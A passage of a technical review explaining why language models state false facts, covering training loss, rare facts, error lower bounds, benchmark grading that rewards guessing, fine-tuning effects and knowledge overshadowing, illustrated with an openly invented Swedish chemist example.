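# Overgeneralisation and knowledge-integration errors as causes of factual hallucination in large language models

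## How language models hold facts and come to state false ones

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and many people use them to look things up. Sometimes a model states something false in the same fluent, assured prose it uses for true statements, which researchers call a hallucination. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the word to research on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source text. Researchers have since applied it to many other kinds of wrong output.

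### Factual hallucination

A factual hallucination is a model's fluent but false statement about the world. In a simple example from Liu and colleagues, a user asks who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, and the model names Haruki Murakami instead of the winner, Jon Fosse.

Misreporting a supplied document is a different fault from stating something false about the world. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives the example of a user who supplies a text that dates Google's founding to 2001. If the model answers from general knowledge that Google was founded in 1998, the answer is true but unfaithful to the text. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) calls misreporting a text faithfulness hallucination and stating a falsehood about the world factuality hallucination. A later survey, *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman,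 2025), keeps this division.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination differently, as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or the user's input, whether or not it is true. Under this definition, a model whose training text stops in 2023 is not hallucinating when it names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics, even though that has been false since the Paris games of 2024. Researchers can apply the definition without settling what is true, which can be hard or contested. But it is less useful for studying why models state falsehoods, because it excludes any false answer that some training document supports, and contradictions between training documents are one of the main suspected causes.

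### Training by prediction

A model acquires most of its facts in pretraining, the stage in which it processes nearly all of its text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point the network gives a probability to every token that might come next, and the training program charges a penalty: the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that did come next. A probability of 1 costs nothing, one half costs 0.69, and one hundredth costs 4.6. The average penalty is the cross-entropy loss,

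$$L(\hat{p}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\,[-\log \hat{p}(x)],$$

where $p$ is the distribution of the training text and $\hat{p}$ the model's. The program keeps adjusting the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, in whatever direction lowers this loss.

An invented example shows which predictions minimise the loss. Tora Wennmark is an obscure Swedish chemist who studied at Lund. The training text has many sentences about where Swedish chemists studied, all of them true, and they name Uppsala 60% of the time, Lund 25% and Stockholm 15%. A model that has learned nothing about individual chemists minimises its average loss, at 0.94, by predicting exactly those probabilities. If it put 98% on Uppsala and 1% on each of the others, the average loss would rise to 1.85, because the loss on each Lund or Stockholm sentence would be 4.6. Moving probability to "I don't know" would also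 raise the loss, because biographies rarely continue that way.

If this model answers questions by sampling from its probabilities, it will be right 44.5% of the time (0.6² + 0.25² + 0.15²). The rest of its answers will be fluent but false, even though the text it learned from contained no errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove more generally, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, that a model fitted to error-free text can still make errors.

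Part of their argument explains why training pushes a model towards matching frequencies. They consider multiplying the probability of every statement that the model rates above some threshold by a factor $s$, then rescaling all probabilities to sum to one. The slope of the loss at $s = 1$ is, up to its sign, the gap between the total probability that the model gives these statements and their share of the training text. If there is a gap, a small change in $s$ lowers the loss, so training can still improve the model. A model without the gap is calibrated in a weak sense, since it can still be wrong in many single cases, just as a weather forecaster whose average forecast matches the average rainfall can be wrong on many days.

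This describes a model that has only been pretrained. Developers then train it further on example answers and feedback, which can teach it abstention, or declining to answer, for instance by saying "I don't know". This training does not always work. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all of them wrong.

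### Where the facts are

A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from its trained weights, without documents or search. Each fact in it amounts to a conditional probability rather than a record stored during training. For example, the model has learned Wennmark's university if it gives "Lund" a high probability after "Tora Wennmark studied at" and after other wordings of the same statement.

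Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, summarise earlier findings on how the network retrieves a fact. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, while feed-forward layers process each position separately. An early attention layer gathers the pieces of the person's name at its last token. The feed-forward layers then act somewhat like a lookup table, with the name as the key and facts about the person as the values. A late attention layer selects the fact needed to complete the sentence, here the university, and moves it to the position where the next word is predicted.

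The weights that hold facts about Wennmark also hold facts about everyone else. When Zucchet and colleagues trained an already trained model on facts about a new set of people, its accuracy on the original set collapsed within a few hundred steps. The attention patterns hardly changed, so the new facts had probably overwritten parts of the old ones in the feed-forward layers.

### The long tail

People write a lot about a few things and very little about most. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, describe this distribution as a steep power law. Einstein's birthday appears many times in the training text, while Wennmark's may appear only once, in an obituary. Long-tail facts are those that appear rarely in the training text. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) uses the term "monofacts" for those that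 appear exactly once.

Models are much better at recalling facts that appear often in their training data. *From Data to Knowledge* (Christoph, Ploner and colleagues, 2025) trained eight small models on English Wikipedia and counted how many sentences mentioned both halves of each fact, such as a country and its capital. The models picked the right answer from a list 26% to 33% of the time for facts with fewer than 1,024 such sentences, and 79% to 89% of the time for more common facts. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) also trained models on Wikipedia and tested them on questions mostly about tail facts. Accuracy was 7.4% overall and 66% where the subject and the answer often appeared together. The number of times they appeared together predicted accuracy better than the popularity of the subject's Wikipedia page did, so accuracy about Wennmark should depend more on how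 many passages mention her together with Lund than on how famous she is.

All these models are far smaller than commercial ones, and their absolute scores are weak evidence of how a current chatbot would perform. Researchers also use "rare" for anything from a fact that appears once in the training data to one that appears a thousand times, so studies with conflicting results on rare facts may have tested facts of different rarity.

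### Four ways to get Wennmark's university wrong

The simplest possibility is that the model never learned the fact, because the training text did not contain it, or contained it once and left no usable trace in the weights. The model can then rely only on the general pattern for Swedish chemists, so its most likely answer is Uppsala.

But the model may have learned the fact and still answer Uppsala. It answers Lund when the question is worded favourably, whereas in an ordinary question the words "Swedish chemist" and "studied at" make Uppsala so likely that the model gives it instead. This is overgeneralisation, which means applying a common pattern to a case where a rarer fact holds. Researchers call it knowledge overshadowing when a more common fact suppresses a rarer one that shares most of its wording.

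The error may also come from conflicting sources. Wennmark's obituary gives Lund, but a biographical dictionary gives Uppsala because its compilers confused her with a namesake, and several websites copied the dictionary. The model's weights then hold incompatible versions of one fact, which is called intra-memory conflict, and the version it outputs may depend on the wording of the question.

A different question shows the fourth failure: in what year did the university where Wennmark studied open? The model answers 1477, the year for Uppsala, although when asked separately it answers that she studied at Lund and that Lund dates from 1666. It stores both facts but does not combine them. Researchers call this a two-hop question because the answer requires two facts linked by an item that the question does not name. Failures to combine facts and errors from conflicting sources are both knowledge-integration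 errors, which occur when a model combines or reconciles several pieces of stored knowledge.

Each of these four explanations can account for different errors by the same model. They are hard to tell apart from the model's output alone, because three of them predict the same answer, "Uppsala". Distinguishing them requires knowing what the training text contained, what the weights retain of it, and what the model answers when the question changes. Bang and colleagues divide the causes differently, into missing knowledge, contradictory or noisy data, and modelling error. The last category is broad enough to include both a dominant pattern and a failure to join facts.

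### How researchers study the causes

The simplest test is the closed-book question, which a model must answer from parametric knowledge alone. It works on any model, including commercial ones whose makers disclose nothing, and it shows how often the model is right, wrong or abstains, but not why. A wrong answer may mean that the fact is absent or that a stronger association overrode it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) observe in *Physics of Language Models* that even a right answer is ambiguous, because a model trained on the web may have extracted it from a biography or memorised it from a nearly identical question in training.

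Allen-Zhu and Li invented 100,000 people, each with a unique name and six attributes, including birth date, university and employer. They drew most of the attributes at random and independently, so that nothing else about a person would reveal their university. They wrote a short biography of each person from stock sentences and pretrained models on these texts alone. They then taught the models the question format using half of the people and tested them on the other half. Because they wrote every sentence, they knew exactly how often and in what words each fact had appeared.

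The method showed that a model can store a fact without being able to answer questions about it. Models trained on one biography per person could complete its sentences but usually failed the questions. In a companion instalment, *Physics of Language Models* (2023) reports average accuracy of 9.7% with one biography per person, and 96.6% with five that varied the wording and shuffled the sentences. So "the model never learned it" can mean either that the model didn't store the fact or that it stored the fact but can't use it to answer questions. The number of times a fact appears in training is only one factor in whether the model learns it.

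Zucchet and colleagues used a version of the same data to track learning during training. The loss quickly fell to the lowest level a model can reach if it has learned the overall distribution of universities, employers and so on, but nothing about any individual. It stayed there for a time almost proportional to the number of people in the data before the model began to learn facts about individuals. As soon as it did, it also began to give confident wrong answers about people who weren't in its training text, though with less confidence than for people who were. Before that point, it had assigned probabilities to the possible answers roughly in line with their frequencies. At least in this setting, then, models do go through a stage where they have learned only the general pattern for Swedish chemists.

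It is unclear how far that carries over to real text. The networks are small (44 million parameters, or adjustable weights, in the main experiments of Zucchet and colleagues), and the invented world is unusually tidy. If birthplace does not predict university, no more common pattern tied to birthplace can override the truth, and sources conflict only if the experimenter makes them. Invented biographies are best suited to studying the first of Wennmark's troubles, the fact that was never learned, and can address the others only when the experimenter builds them in.

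Real training text is messy, and researchers can study it only if they can search it. Companies seldom disclose theirs, so Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) published a training corpus of three trillion tokens, described in *Dolma*. The Allen Institute for AI releases its OLMo models with their training data, and *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes its tool for tracing a model's output back to that data. When a model's data is undisclosed, researchers count facts in a public corpus and hope that the private one is similar. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested 32 models this way and therefore presents its findings on frequency as associations only.

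In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) used the open training corpus of OLMo 2 to find things that appear in it exactly once, and compared the model's answers with its internal activations. A simple classifier applied to the activations scored 84% on these rare facts, while the model's outputs scored 54%. This suggests that the model stores some facts that it fails to state, though the two figures come from different tests, and a classifier can pick up information that the model doesn't use. The largest model scored above 80% on questions from its training text and about 44% on questions about later events, but the gap is this large partly because the main analysis excluded every later-event question that any of the three models could answer in open form.

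Counting mentions in a text introduces errors of its own. Ye and colleagues searched for exact names, so their search misses a text that calls Wennmark "the Lund chemist" or just "she". Gottesman and colleagues avoided this by labelling every mention in their Wikipedia corpus, including pronouns, and their search found more correct passages than name matching did for roughly two thirds to four fifths of the entities they tested. Adding nicknames and aliases made name matching less accurate, since "Buffalo" can mean a city, an animal or a football team. Christoph and colleagues can overcount, because they count a fact whenever both names appear in the same sentence, even if the sentence doesn't say how the two are related. Careful labelling is feasible on Wikipedia, but Wikipedia contains fewer contradictions than the open web, so it is a poor place to look for errors that come from conflicting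 sources.

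## The view that rare facts are missing and the model guesses

The first explanation is that a model gets Wennmark's university wrong because it never learned the fact and guesses a plausible answer instead. If so, accuracy should rise with the number of times a fact appears in the training data. Two groups tested this in 2022.

### Accuracy and the number of mentions

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents from which a model could have learned each answer. For a question about the poet Dante's birthplace, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of trivia questions correctly when about ten documents mentioned both the subject of the question and the answer, and more than 55% when about ten thousand did.

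Kandpal and colleagues also looked at human answers to check whether questions about rare things are just harder. People who could read the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest documents, while the models did worst on them.

They also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, once on a large web corpus and once on the same corpus without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had many relevant documents in the full corpus. It hardly changed on questions that had few, because the first model had already got most of them wrong despite having seen those few documents.

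Fewer documents probably state the fact than the counts suggest. Of 300 documents the researchers read, 33% contained enough to answer the question, and another 27% were relevant but insufficient. Ten "relevant" documents may therefore include only three or four that state the fact.

In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) measured popularity by monthly Wikipedia page views instead. Their test, PopQA, has 14,000 questions of 16 types, such as who directed a film or what someone's occupation is. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 15%, one with 20 billion scored 16%, and GPT-3 scored 19%. *Head-to-Tail* (2023) found that GPT-4's accuracy also fell as subjects became more obscure.

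The two 2022 studies differ on how much increasing model size helps with rare facts. Mallen and colleagues found almost all of the improvement on popular subjects. Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy on rare facts rose steadily, but so slowly that by their estimate a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people. All these models are several generations old, so neither the scores nor the forecast is a guide to current models.

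PopQA also gave an early look at how models guess. When a type of question had few possible answers, models often gave the most common one, such as "red" for questions about colour. Accuracy on questions about countries was high even when the subject was obscure, apparently because models could guess correctly from clues in the names. A correct answer about an obscure subject is therefore weak evidence that the model learned the fact.

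These results fit the view that rare facts are missing, but they don't prove it. A document that mentions Wennmark and Lund might supply a fact the model lacks. It might also strengthen a fact the model already stores, so that the model can answer Lund instead of Uppsala. Accuracy would rise with the number of documents in both cases.

### How often a model must guess wrong

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, derived a minimum error rate for facts missing from the training text. They started from Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed.

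Suppose a training text states someone's birthday 100 million times, and 20 million of these statements are the only mention of that person's birthday. The singleton rate is the share of such one-off statements:

$$\mathrm{sr} = \frac{\text{birthdays that appear exactly once}}{\text{all birthday statements}} = \frac{20\ \text{million}}{100\ \text{million}} = 0.2.$$

This number estimates how often the next birthday statement from the same source would be about someone new. A statement removed at random from the 100 million can stand in for the next one. It is about someone new only if that person's birthday appears nowhere else in the text, and the chance of that is 20%.

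Under this argument, the model's errors therefore fall on people whose birthdays never appeared in the text. Wennmark is a singleton because her birthday appears only once, in an obituary. Counting singletons helps to estimate how many people's birthdays are missing, but a model could still memorise hers.

Kalai and colleagues extended the argument in 2025 to cover questions and the answer "I don't know". Their theorem assumes that each question has one right answer, which chance picked uniformly from a fixed set and independently of every other answer. It also assumes that the training text contains no errors, that there is only one way to write each answer, and that questions about each person come up as often as they do in the text. Under these conditions, for any training method, with a probability of at least 99%,

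$$\mathrm{err} \ \ge\ \mathrm{sr} - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta.$$

Here err is the share of false answers, $E$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and $N$ is the number of training examples. The last term, $\delta$, is the calibration gap between the model's probabilities and the frequencies in the training text. Pretraining tends to reduce this gap.

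The birthday example has 364 wrong dates, so the second term is 0.005. With 100 million statements, the third term is 0.015. A model with no calibration gap must therefore give a false date at least 18% of the time. With one million statements and the same singleton rate, the third term rises to 0.118 and the minimum falls below 8%.

Kalai and colleagues also prove that the bound is nearly as high as it could be. In the larger example, at least one calibrated model errs no more than 20.1% of the time. A model could come close to that rate by memorising every birthday in the text and picking a date at random for everyone else.

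The proof compares writing true statements with recognising them. It uses a mixture of statements in which half are true, drawn in proportion to their frequency in the training text, and half are false, drawn at random. There are $|\mathcal{V}|$ possible true statements and $|\mathcal{E}|$ possible false ones. The model is used as a classifier by counting a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$.

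This classifier can make two kinds of mistake:

- It can pass false statements. Each of these has a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so the share of false statements that pass is less than the probability with which the model writes one of them.
- It can reject true statements. Their share of the training text equals, to within $\delta$, the total probability that the model gives to everything below the threshold. True statements can account for at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ of that probability, and the rest belongs to false ones.

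Adding the two together gives

$$\mathrm{err} \ \ge\ 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{class}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta,$$

where $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{class}}$ is the classifier's error rate on the mixture. No classifier can tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones for a person whose birthday it has never encountered. A calibrated model must therefore sometimes write false dates for such people.

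### Patterned facts and abstention

The theorem covers only arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts. It doesn't predict errors in arithmetic, because a model can learn the rules from examples. Kalai and Vempala's version allows for some regularity, but the bound weakens as the facts become more predictable. One of their examples is what people ate for lunch. If many people eat the same lunch every day, a model can learn their habits and make fewer errors about meals that the training text never mentions.

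Swedish chemists went to Uppsala more often than to Lund or Stockholm, so Wennmark's university was not drawn uniformly at random from the three. With only two wrong answers, the second term of the bound equals one, which makes the bound negative. The theorem is strongest for birthdays, where there is hardly any pattern to overgeneralise.

The argument also doesn't cover facts that are repeated often. Kalai and Vempala point out that the title of a research article usually appears many times on the web, in publication lists and in other articles. Their argument therefore doesn't explain why models invent references, which was one of the most notorious kinds of hallucination when they wrote. One possible cause they suggest is that a model lacks the capacity to store every title along with everything else.

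A model can avoid the bound by abstaining. If the model in the birthday example answers "I don't know" about everyone whose birthday it never encountered, it puts 20% of its probability on answers that never occur in the training text, which always gave a date. That makes $\delta$ equal to 0.2, which cancels the singleton rate and lowers the minimum error rate to zero. However, the model then fits the training text less well, which pretraining penalises.

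Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the claim that hallucination is inevitable. A program that looked up a fixed list of questions in a database and otherwise answered "I don't know" would never hallucinate, though it would predict text poorly. In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) argue that every model must hallucinate on some input, but they count any mismatch with the designated answer as a hallucination, so their proof does not distinguish declining to answer from answering falsely.

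### Why guessing survives later training

Developers could in principle train a model to abstain whenever it lacks a fact. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess because of how the field grades them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, even guessing a date at random, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used this kind of grading.

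Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability $p$ then expects

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points for answering, which is above zero only if $p$ is greater than $t$. Kalai and colleagues have since called such tests "open rubric" evaluations.

The rule discourages blind guesses more readily than guesses from a strong pattern. At a threshold of 0.5, a model that knows neither Wennmark's birthday nor her university should decline to give a date, but it should still answer Uppsala, because that guess is right for 60% of Swedish chemists. At a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so answering Uppsala has an expected score of −3 and the model should abstain.

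Kalai and colleagues show that current grading rewards guessing, but they did not test how much of the guessing in deployed models comes from this grading. In a talk on the work, Vempala called it "entirely theoretical".

### What the guess looks like

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, traced the guesses to fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers train a model on example questions and answers. Some of these examples concern things the model never learned in pretraining. It has nothing to connect the question with the answer, but it can still lower its loss by learning what answers to such questions tend to look like. Kang and colleagues define the best "blind guess" as the single distribution of answers that minimises the total loss over all unfamiliar examples:

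$$P_{\mathrm{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i),$$

where $s_i$ is the training signal for example $i$, such as the target answer. They predicted that a model would drift towards this distribution as questions became less familiar.

They tested this on Llama 2 7B, a small open model, with multiple-choice questions. In one version of the fine-tuning data, the right answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over the letters A to D, while the right answers to unfamiliar ones were split equally between B and C. On new questions that were familiar, the model tended to predict the correct letter. As the questions became less familiar, its predictions approached half B and half C. When the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples used all four letters equally, the predictions instead approached an even spread over all four.

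For open trivia questions, the researchers replaced the answers to unfamiliar training examples with "I don't know". The model then abstained more often as new questions became less familiar. When the training data contained just as many "I don't know" labels but did not reserve them for unfamiliar questions, the model's rate of abstention no longer depended on familiarity. To learn when to abstain, the model needed the labels to match the gaps in its own knowledge.

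Kang and colleagues also trained models with reinforcement learning, giving 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, so a random guess among four options earns −1.75 on average. On unfamiliar questions, models guessed if abstaining also earned −3 and declined to answer if it earned 0. This supports Kalai and colleagues' argument about incentives, at least for a small model that receives the reward directly.

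The blind guess is the same for every unfamiliar question, but a guess about Wennmark's university presumably depends on the words "Swedish chemist". The multiple-choice experiment shows that fine-tuning can set an arbitrary default answer, such as B or C. The trivia experiment sorted answers only into correct, incorrect and "I don't know", so it doesn't show which false answers a model tends to give.

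Fine-tuning a model on unfamiliar facts can also make it worse at recalling familiar ones. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) asked PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, each question many times, with ten different sets of worked examples. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never produced the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

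The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When the researchers stopped training after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown examples did almost no harm, because the model had learned few of them. Over 50 passes it learned them all, and accuracy on the test questions fell. Across all the runs, test accuracy fell by about 0.8 percentage points for each tenth of the fine-tuning set that consisted of unknown facts the model had learned, and rose by about 0.7 points for each tenth that consisted of known facts it had learned.

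The losses included facts the model had known well. On test questions it had always answered correctly before fine-tuning, its accuracy was 56% after 50 passes over unknown facts alone, compared with 98% after 50 passes over well-known facts. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question absent from the fine-tuning data. For instance, training on where places are located could make the model worse at naming who founded something.

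Gekhman and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to give answers that its existing knowledge did not support. But the new facts may instead have overwritten old ones, as happened in the small networks of Zucchet and colleagues. A third possibility is that newly learned answers became more likely even in irrelevant contexts, an effect that Sun and colleagues found, according to *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025). All three accounts predict false answers to questions that the model could once answer, so a false answer does not show that the fact was missing from the start.

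Replacing the unknown answers in the training data with "I don't know" led to far fewer wrong answers. After 50 passes through a training set of half known and half unknown facts, the model answered every test question and got 61% wrong. With the new labels, it got 21% wrong and abstained on 44%, while its right answers fell only from 39% to 34%. This result is consistent with both a learned habit and overwriting, because the new labels stop training the model to give unsupported answers and also remove the new facts that could overwrite old ones. Gekhman and colleagues ran all of these experiments on one model.

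The networks trained by Zucchet and colleagues guessed from overall frequencies before they had learned about any individual, as the simplest version of the missing-fact view would suggest. At first they attended little to a person's name and relied mainly on the words that identify the kind of fact, such as "studied at". When some people appeared much more often than others, the networks began learning individuals sooner, but the rarest people then limited how quickly they could learn about everyone.

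The simplest version of this view does not explain why the same networks later became overconfident about people they had never encountered. A model that recognised a new name as unfamiliar could have based its answer on the overall frequencies. But the mechanism that retrieves facts for known names presumably also produces answers for unknown ones. A guess about Wennmark might then depend on chance similarities between her name and other people's, as well as on how often Swedish chemists went to Uppsala.

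### Questions about things that do not exist

If models guess when they lack a fact, they should also guess about things that don't exist. For *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) invented 62,411 terms and names by recombining parts of real ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Battle for Wagner". They kept only those with no match in Dolma, an open training corpus, and tested 23 models on them. They counted any answer other than an abstention as a hallucination.

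Together, six open models hallucinated in 16% of their answers when asked whether something existed and in 33% when asked what it meant. Rates varied widely between models, with Gemma 3 12B hallucinating in 73% of its answers overall and Llama 3.1 8B in 7%. Recent commercial models showed the same weakness. Gemini 3.6 Flash wrongly accepted 6% of invented terms when asked whether they existed, but made up meanings for 42% when asked what they meant. The wording of a question can therefore lead a model to guess even when it can recognise that it doesn't know the term.

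Larger models were not reliably more cautious. Llama 3.3 70B explained 51% of the invented terms, compared with 26% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama. More reasoning helped one model, GPT-OSS 20B, which explained 55% at its low reasoning setting and 41% at its medium one. Jung and Gonen also checked 64 abstentions by hand and found false claims about related things in 17% of them.

They then compared invented concepts with rare ones, which had at most 15 matches in Dolma, and common ones, which had at least 500. They measured how often models abstained across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset. Abstention on invented concepts correlated at 0.78 with abstention on rare ones, but only at 0.31 with abstention on common ones. When models did abstain, they also did so in similar ways for invented and rare concepts, for instance in how often they expressed uncertainty or suggested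 that the user had made a typo.

This is good evidence that a model often responds to a rare concept much as it does to one it cannot have learned, but weaker evidence that the rare facts are absent from its weights. The comparison measures how often and in what way models decline to answer, and a model that stores a rare fact weakly might decline just as much as one that never learned it. Some models also abstain often in general. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, did well on invented concepts partly because it often abstained on real ones too.

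### Which wrong answer appears

The main objection to the statistical argument is that it gives a rate of error but doesn't explain which errors a model makes. The theorem predicts that a model will give false birthdays, but it doesn't distinguish between the 364 wrong dates. It cannot explain why a model would answer Uppsala rather than Stockholm, and it was errors favouring a common answer that led researchers to look for overgeneralisation.

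Defenders of the missing-fact view can reply that ordinary training supplies the guess, since a model that has learned only the general pattern will favour Uppsala. The view then predicts that errors will scatter when facts are arbitrary, which fits the three different birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai. It also predicts that errors will cluster when facts follow a pattern, which fits the answer "red" in PopQA. Fine-tuning can shift these default guesses, as Kang and colleagues showed.

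The invented concepts strengthen this reply. Jung and Gonen describe responses in which a model silently replaces an invented term with a real one that looks similar. Asked about "deathinducing excitation", for example, it might explain the death-inducing signaling complex, a structure in cell biology. The model cannot be suppressing a rarer fact about "deathinducing excitation", because no such fact exists. So when a model gives a common answer in place of a rare one, that is not enough to show that it knew the rare one.

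An occasional right answer does not show that the model learned the fact. Gekhman and colleagues counted a fact as known if the model produced it even once in 170 attempts, most of them with some randomness. A model that had learned only where Swedish chemists tend to study would answer Lund in some of those attempts, and their method would count it as knowing that Wennmark studied there.

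## The view that common knowledge overrides rarer knowledge

A language model asked for a famous singer in North Korea answers "Kim Jong Un", a politician. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) use this example in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* and argue that "North Korea" is so strongly associated with the country's leader that the word "singer" has almost no effect on the answer. The group first described the effect in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024), where one example is a model that names Yoshua Bengio, a man, when asked for female researchers in deep learning.

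Zhang and colleagues argue that how often a fact appears in a model's training data matters less than how often it appears relative to similar facts. A model may fail to state a fact that appears many times in the data because a competing statement with nearly the same wording appears far more often. If rare facts were simply missing from the model, errors would instead depend on the fact's own frequency.

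### Shared and distinguishing wording

The definition of overshadowing uses two groups of true statements that share most of their words. For example, the statements might all have the form "The Swedish chemist … studied at …". The shared wording, $X_{\text{share}}$, is everything except the name and the university, and the name is the distinguishing wording. In the larger group, the names $x_a$ belong to chemists who went to Uppsala, so the answer $Y_a$ is "Uppsala". In the smaller group, the name $x_b$ is Tora Wennmark and the answer $Y_b$ is "Lund". Overshadowing occurs when the model is given the shared wording with Wennmark's name and answers "Uppsala".

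Zhang and colleagues measure the effect with two rates and their ratio:

$$\mathrm{RR} = p(Y_a \mid X_{\text{share}} \odot x_a), \qquad \mathrm{HR} = p(Y_a \mid X_{\text{share}} \odot x_b), \qquad R = \frac{\mathrm{HR}}{\mathrm{RR}}.$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that the distinguishing wording appears somewhere within the shared wording. The recall rate, RR, is how often the model gives the common answer when that answer is right, and the hallucination rate, HR, is how often it gives the same answer when that answer is wrong. The relative hallucination rate, $R$, is HR/RR. If a model answers "Uppsala" to 90% of questions about chemists who studied there and to 45% of questions about chemists who didn't, $R$ is 0.5. If names had no effect on its answers, the two rates would be equal and $R$ would be 1.

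Two features of the training data enter the analysis. Relative popularity is $P = m/n$, where $m$ is the number of statements in the larger group and $n$ the number in the smaller one. Relative length compares the whole question with the part that distinguishes it:

$$L = \frac{\mathrm{len}(X_{\text{share}}) + \mathrm{len}(x_b)}{\mathrm{len}(x_b)}.$$

In "A famous singer in North Korea is", the distinguishing word is one token long and the rest is six, so $L$ is 7.

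### The log-linear law

Nobody can list every sentence on the web that resembles a given fact, so Zhang and colleagues built their own training data from randomly drawn tokens. They set relative popularity at six values from 2:1 to 100:1 and relative length at seven values from 1:1 to 100:1, holding the other ratio at 5:1 each time. They also compared ten models with between 160 million and 13 billion parameters. The data contained no false statements, yet the models still gave the common answer where the rare one was right. The relative hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of each variable:

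$$R(P) = \alpha \log\frac{P}{P_c}, \qquad R(L) = \beta \log\frac{L}{L_c}, \qquad R(S) = \gamma \log\frac{S}{S_c}.$$

Here $S$ is the number of parameters, and the other letters are constants that the researchers fitted to their results.

Suppose that $\alpha$ is 0.3 with logarithms to base 10, and that $P_c$ is 1. If the training text has ten statements that pair Swedish chemists with Uppsala and one that pairs Wennmark with Lund, the rate $R$ is 0.3. With a hundred statements about Uppsala, $R$ is 0.6. Starting from one of each, the first nine extra statements about Uppsala therefore raise $R$ as much as the next ninety. Having ten statements about Wennmark instead of one would bring $R$ back to 0.3.

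Zhang and colleagues then tested whether lines fitted to random tokens could predict error rates in ordinary language. They fine-tuned models on invented facts about the times and places of events, people's gender, negated statements, arithmetic and logic. In one set, five unrelated events all took place in Dubai and a sixth took place in Istanbul. In another, the common statement was "8 < 11" in many wordings and the rare one was "9.8 > 9.11". The predictions had an average relative error of 8.0%, which for a true rate of 50% would mean a prediction of 46% or 54%.

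That agreement is surprising given the group's 2024 results. At a popularity ratio of 10:1, Llama 2 7B's hallucination rate was 79% on random tokens, 46% on the dates of events and 73% on negated questions. Using the random-token rate to predict the rate for event dates would have overestimated it by 72%. Differences in relative length may explain part of the gap, but relative popularity alone evidently does not determine the rate.

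### How far the law can stretch

The logarithm in the formula grows without limit, but a rate cannot exceed 100%. With the illustrative constants, $R$ reaches 1 when the common fact is about 2,150 times as popular as the rare one. Above that ratio, the formula implies that a model gives the common answer more often where it is false than where it is true. Ratios in real text can be far larger than 2,150, so $R$ must eventually grow more slowly than the formula predicts.

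It bends within the range the group tested in 2024, when they fine-tuned nine existing models on random tokens. The figures are hallucination rates in per cent.

| Model | Parameters | 10:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 | 100:1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 160M | 46.6 | 74.2 | 92.6 | 95.8 | 77.3 |
| Pythia | 410M | 57.4 | 76.3 | 88.8 | 92.4 | 78.7 |
| Pythia | 1B | 38.9 | 80.3 | 94.7 | 99.5 | 78.4 |
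| Pythia | 1.4B | 66.3 | 71.1 | 87.8 | 88.2 | 78.4 |
| Pythia | 2.8B | 63.4 | 85.1 | 87.0 | 92.7 | 82.1 |
| Phi-2 | 2.8B | 72.5 | 88.9 | 94.5 | 99.0 | 88.7 |
| GPT-J | 6B | 76.6 | 85.2 | 95.1 | 98.3 | 88.8 |
| Mistral | 7B | 74.3 | 88.1 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 90.6 |
| Llama 2 | 7B | 78.5 | 86.2 | 96.3 | 100.0 | 90.3 |

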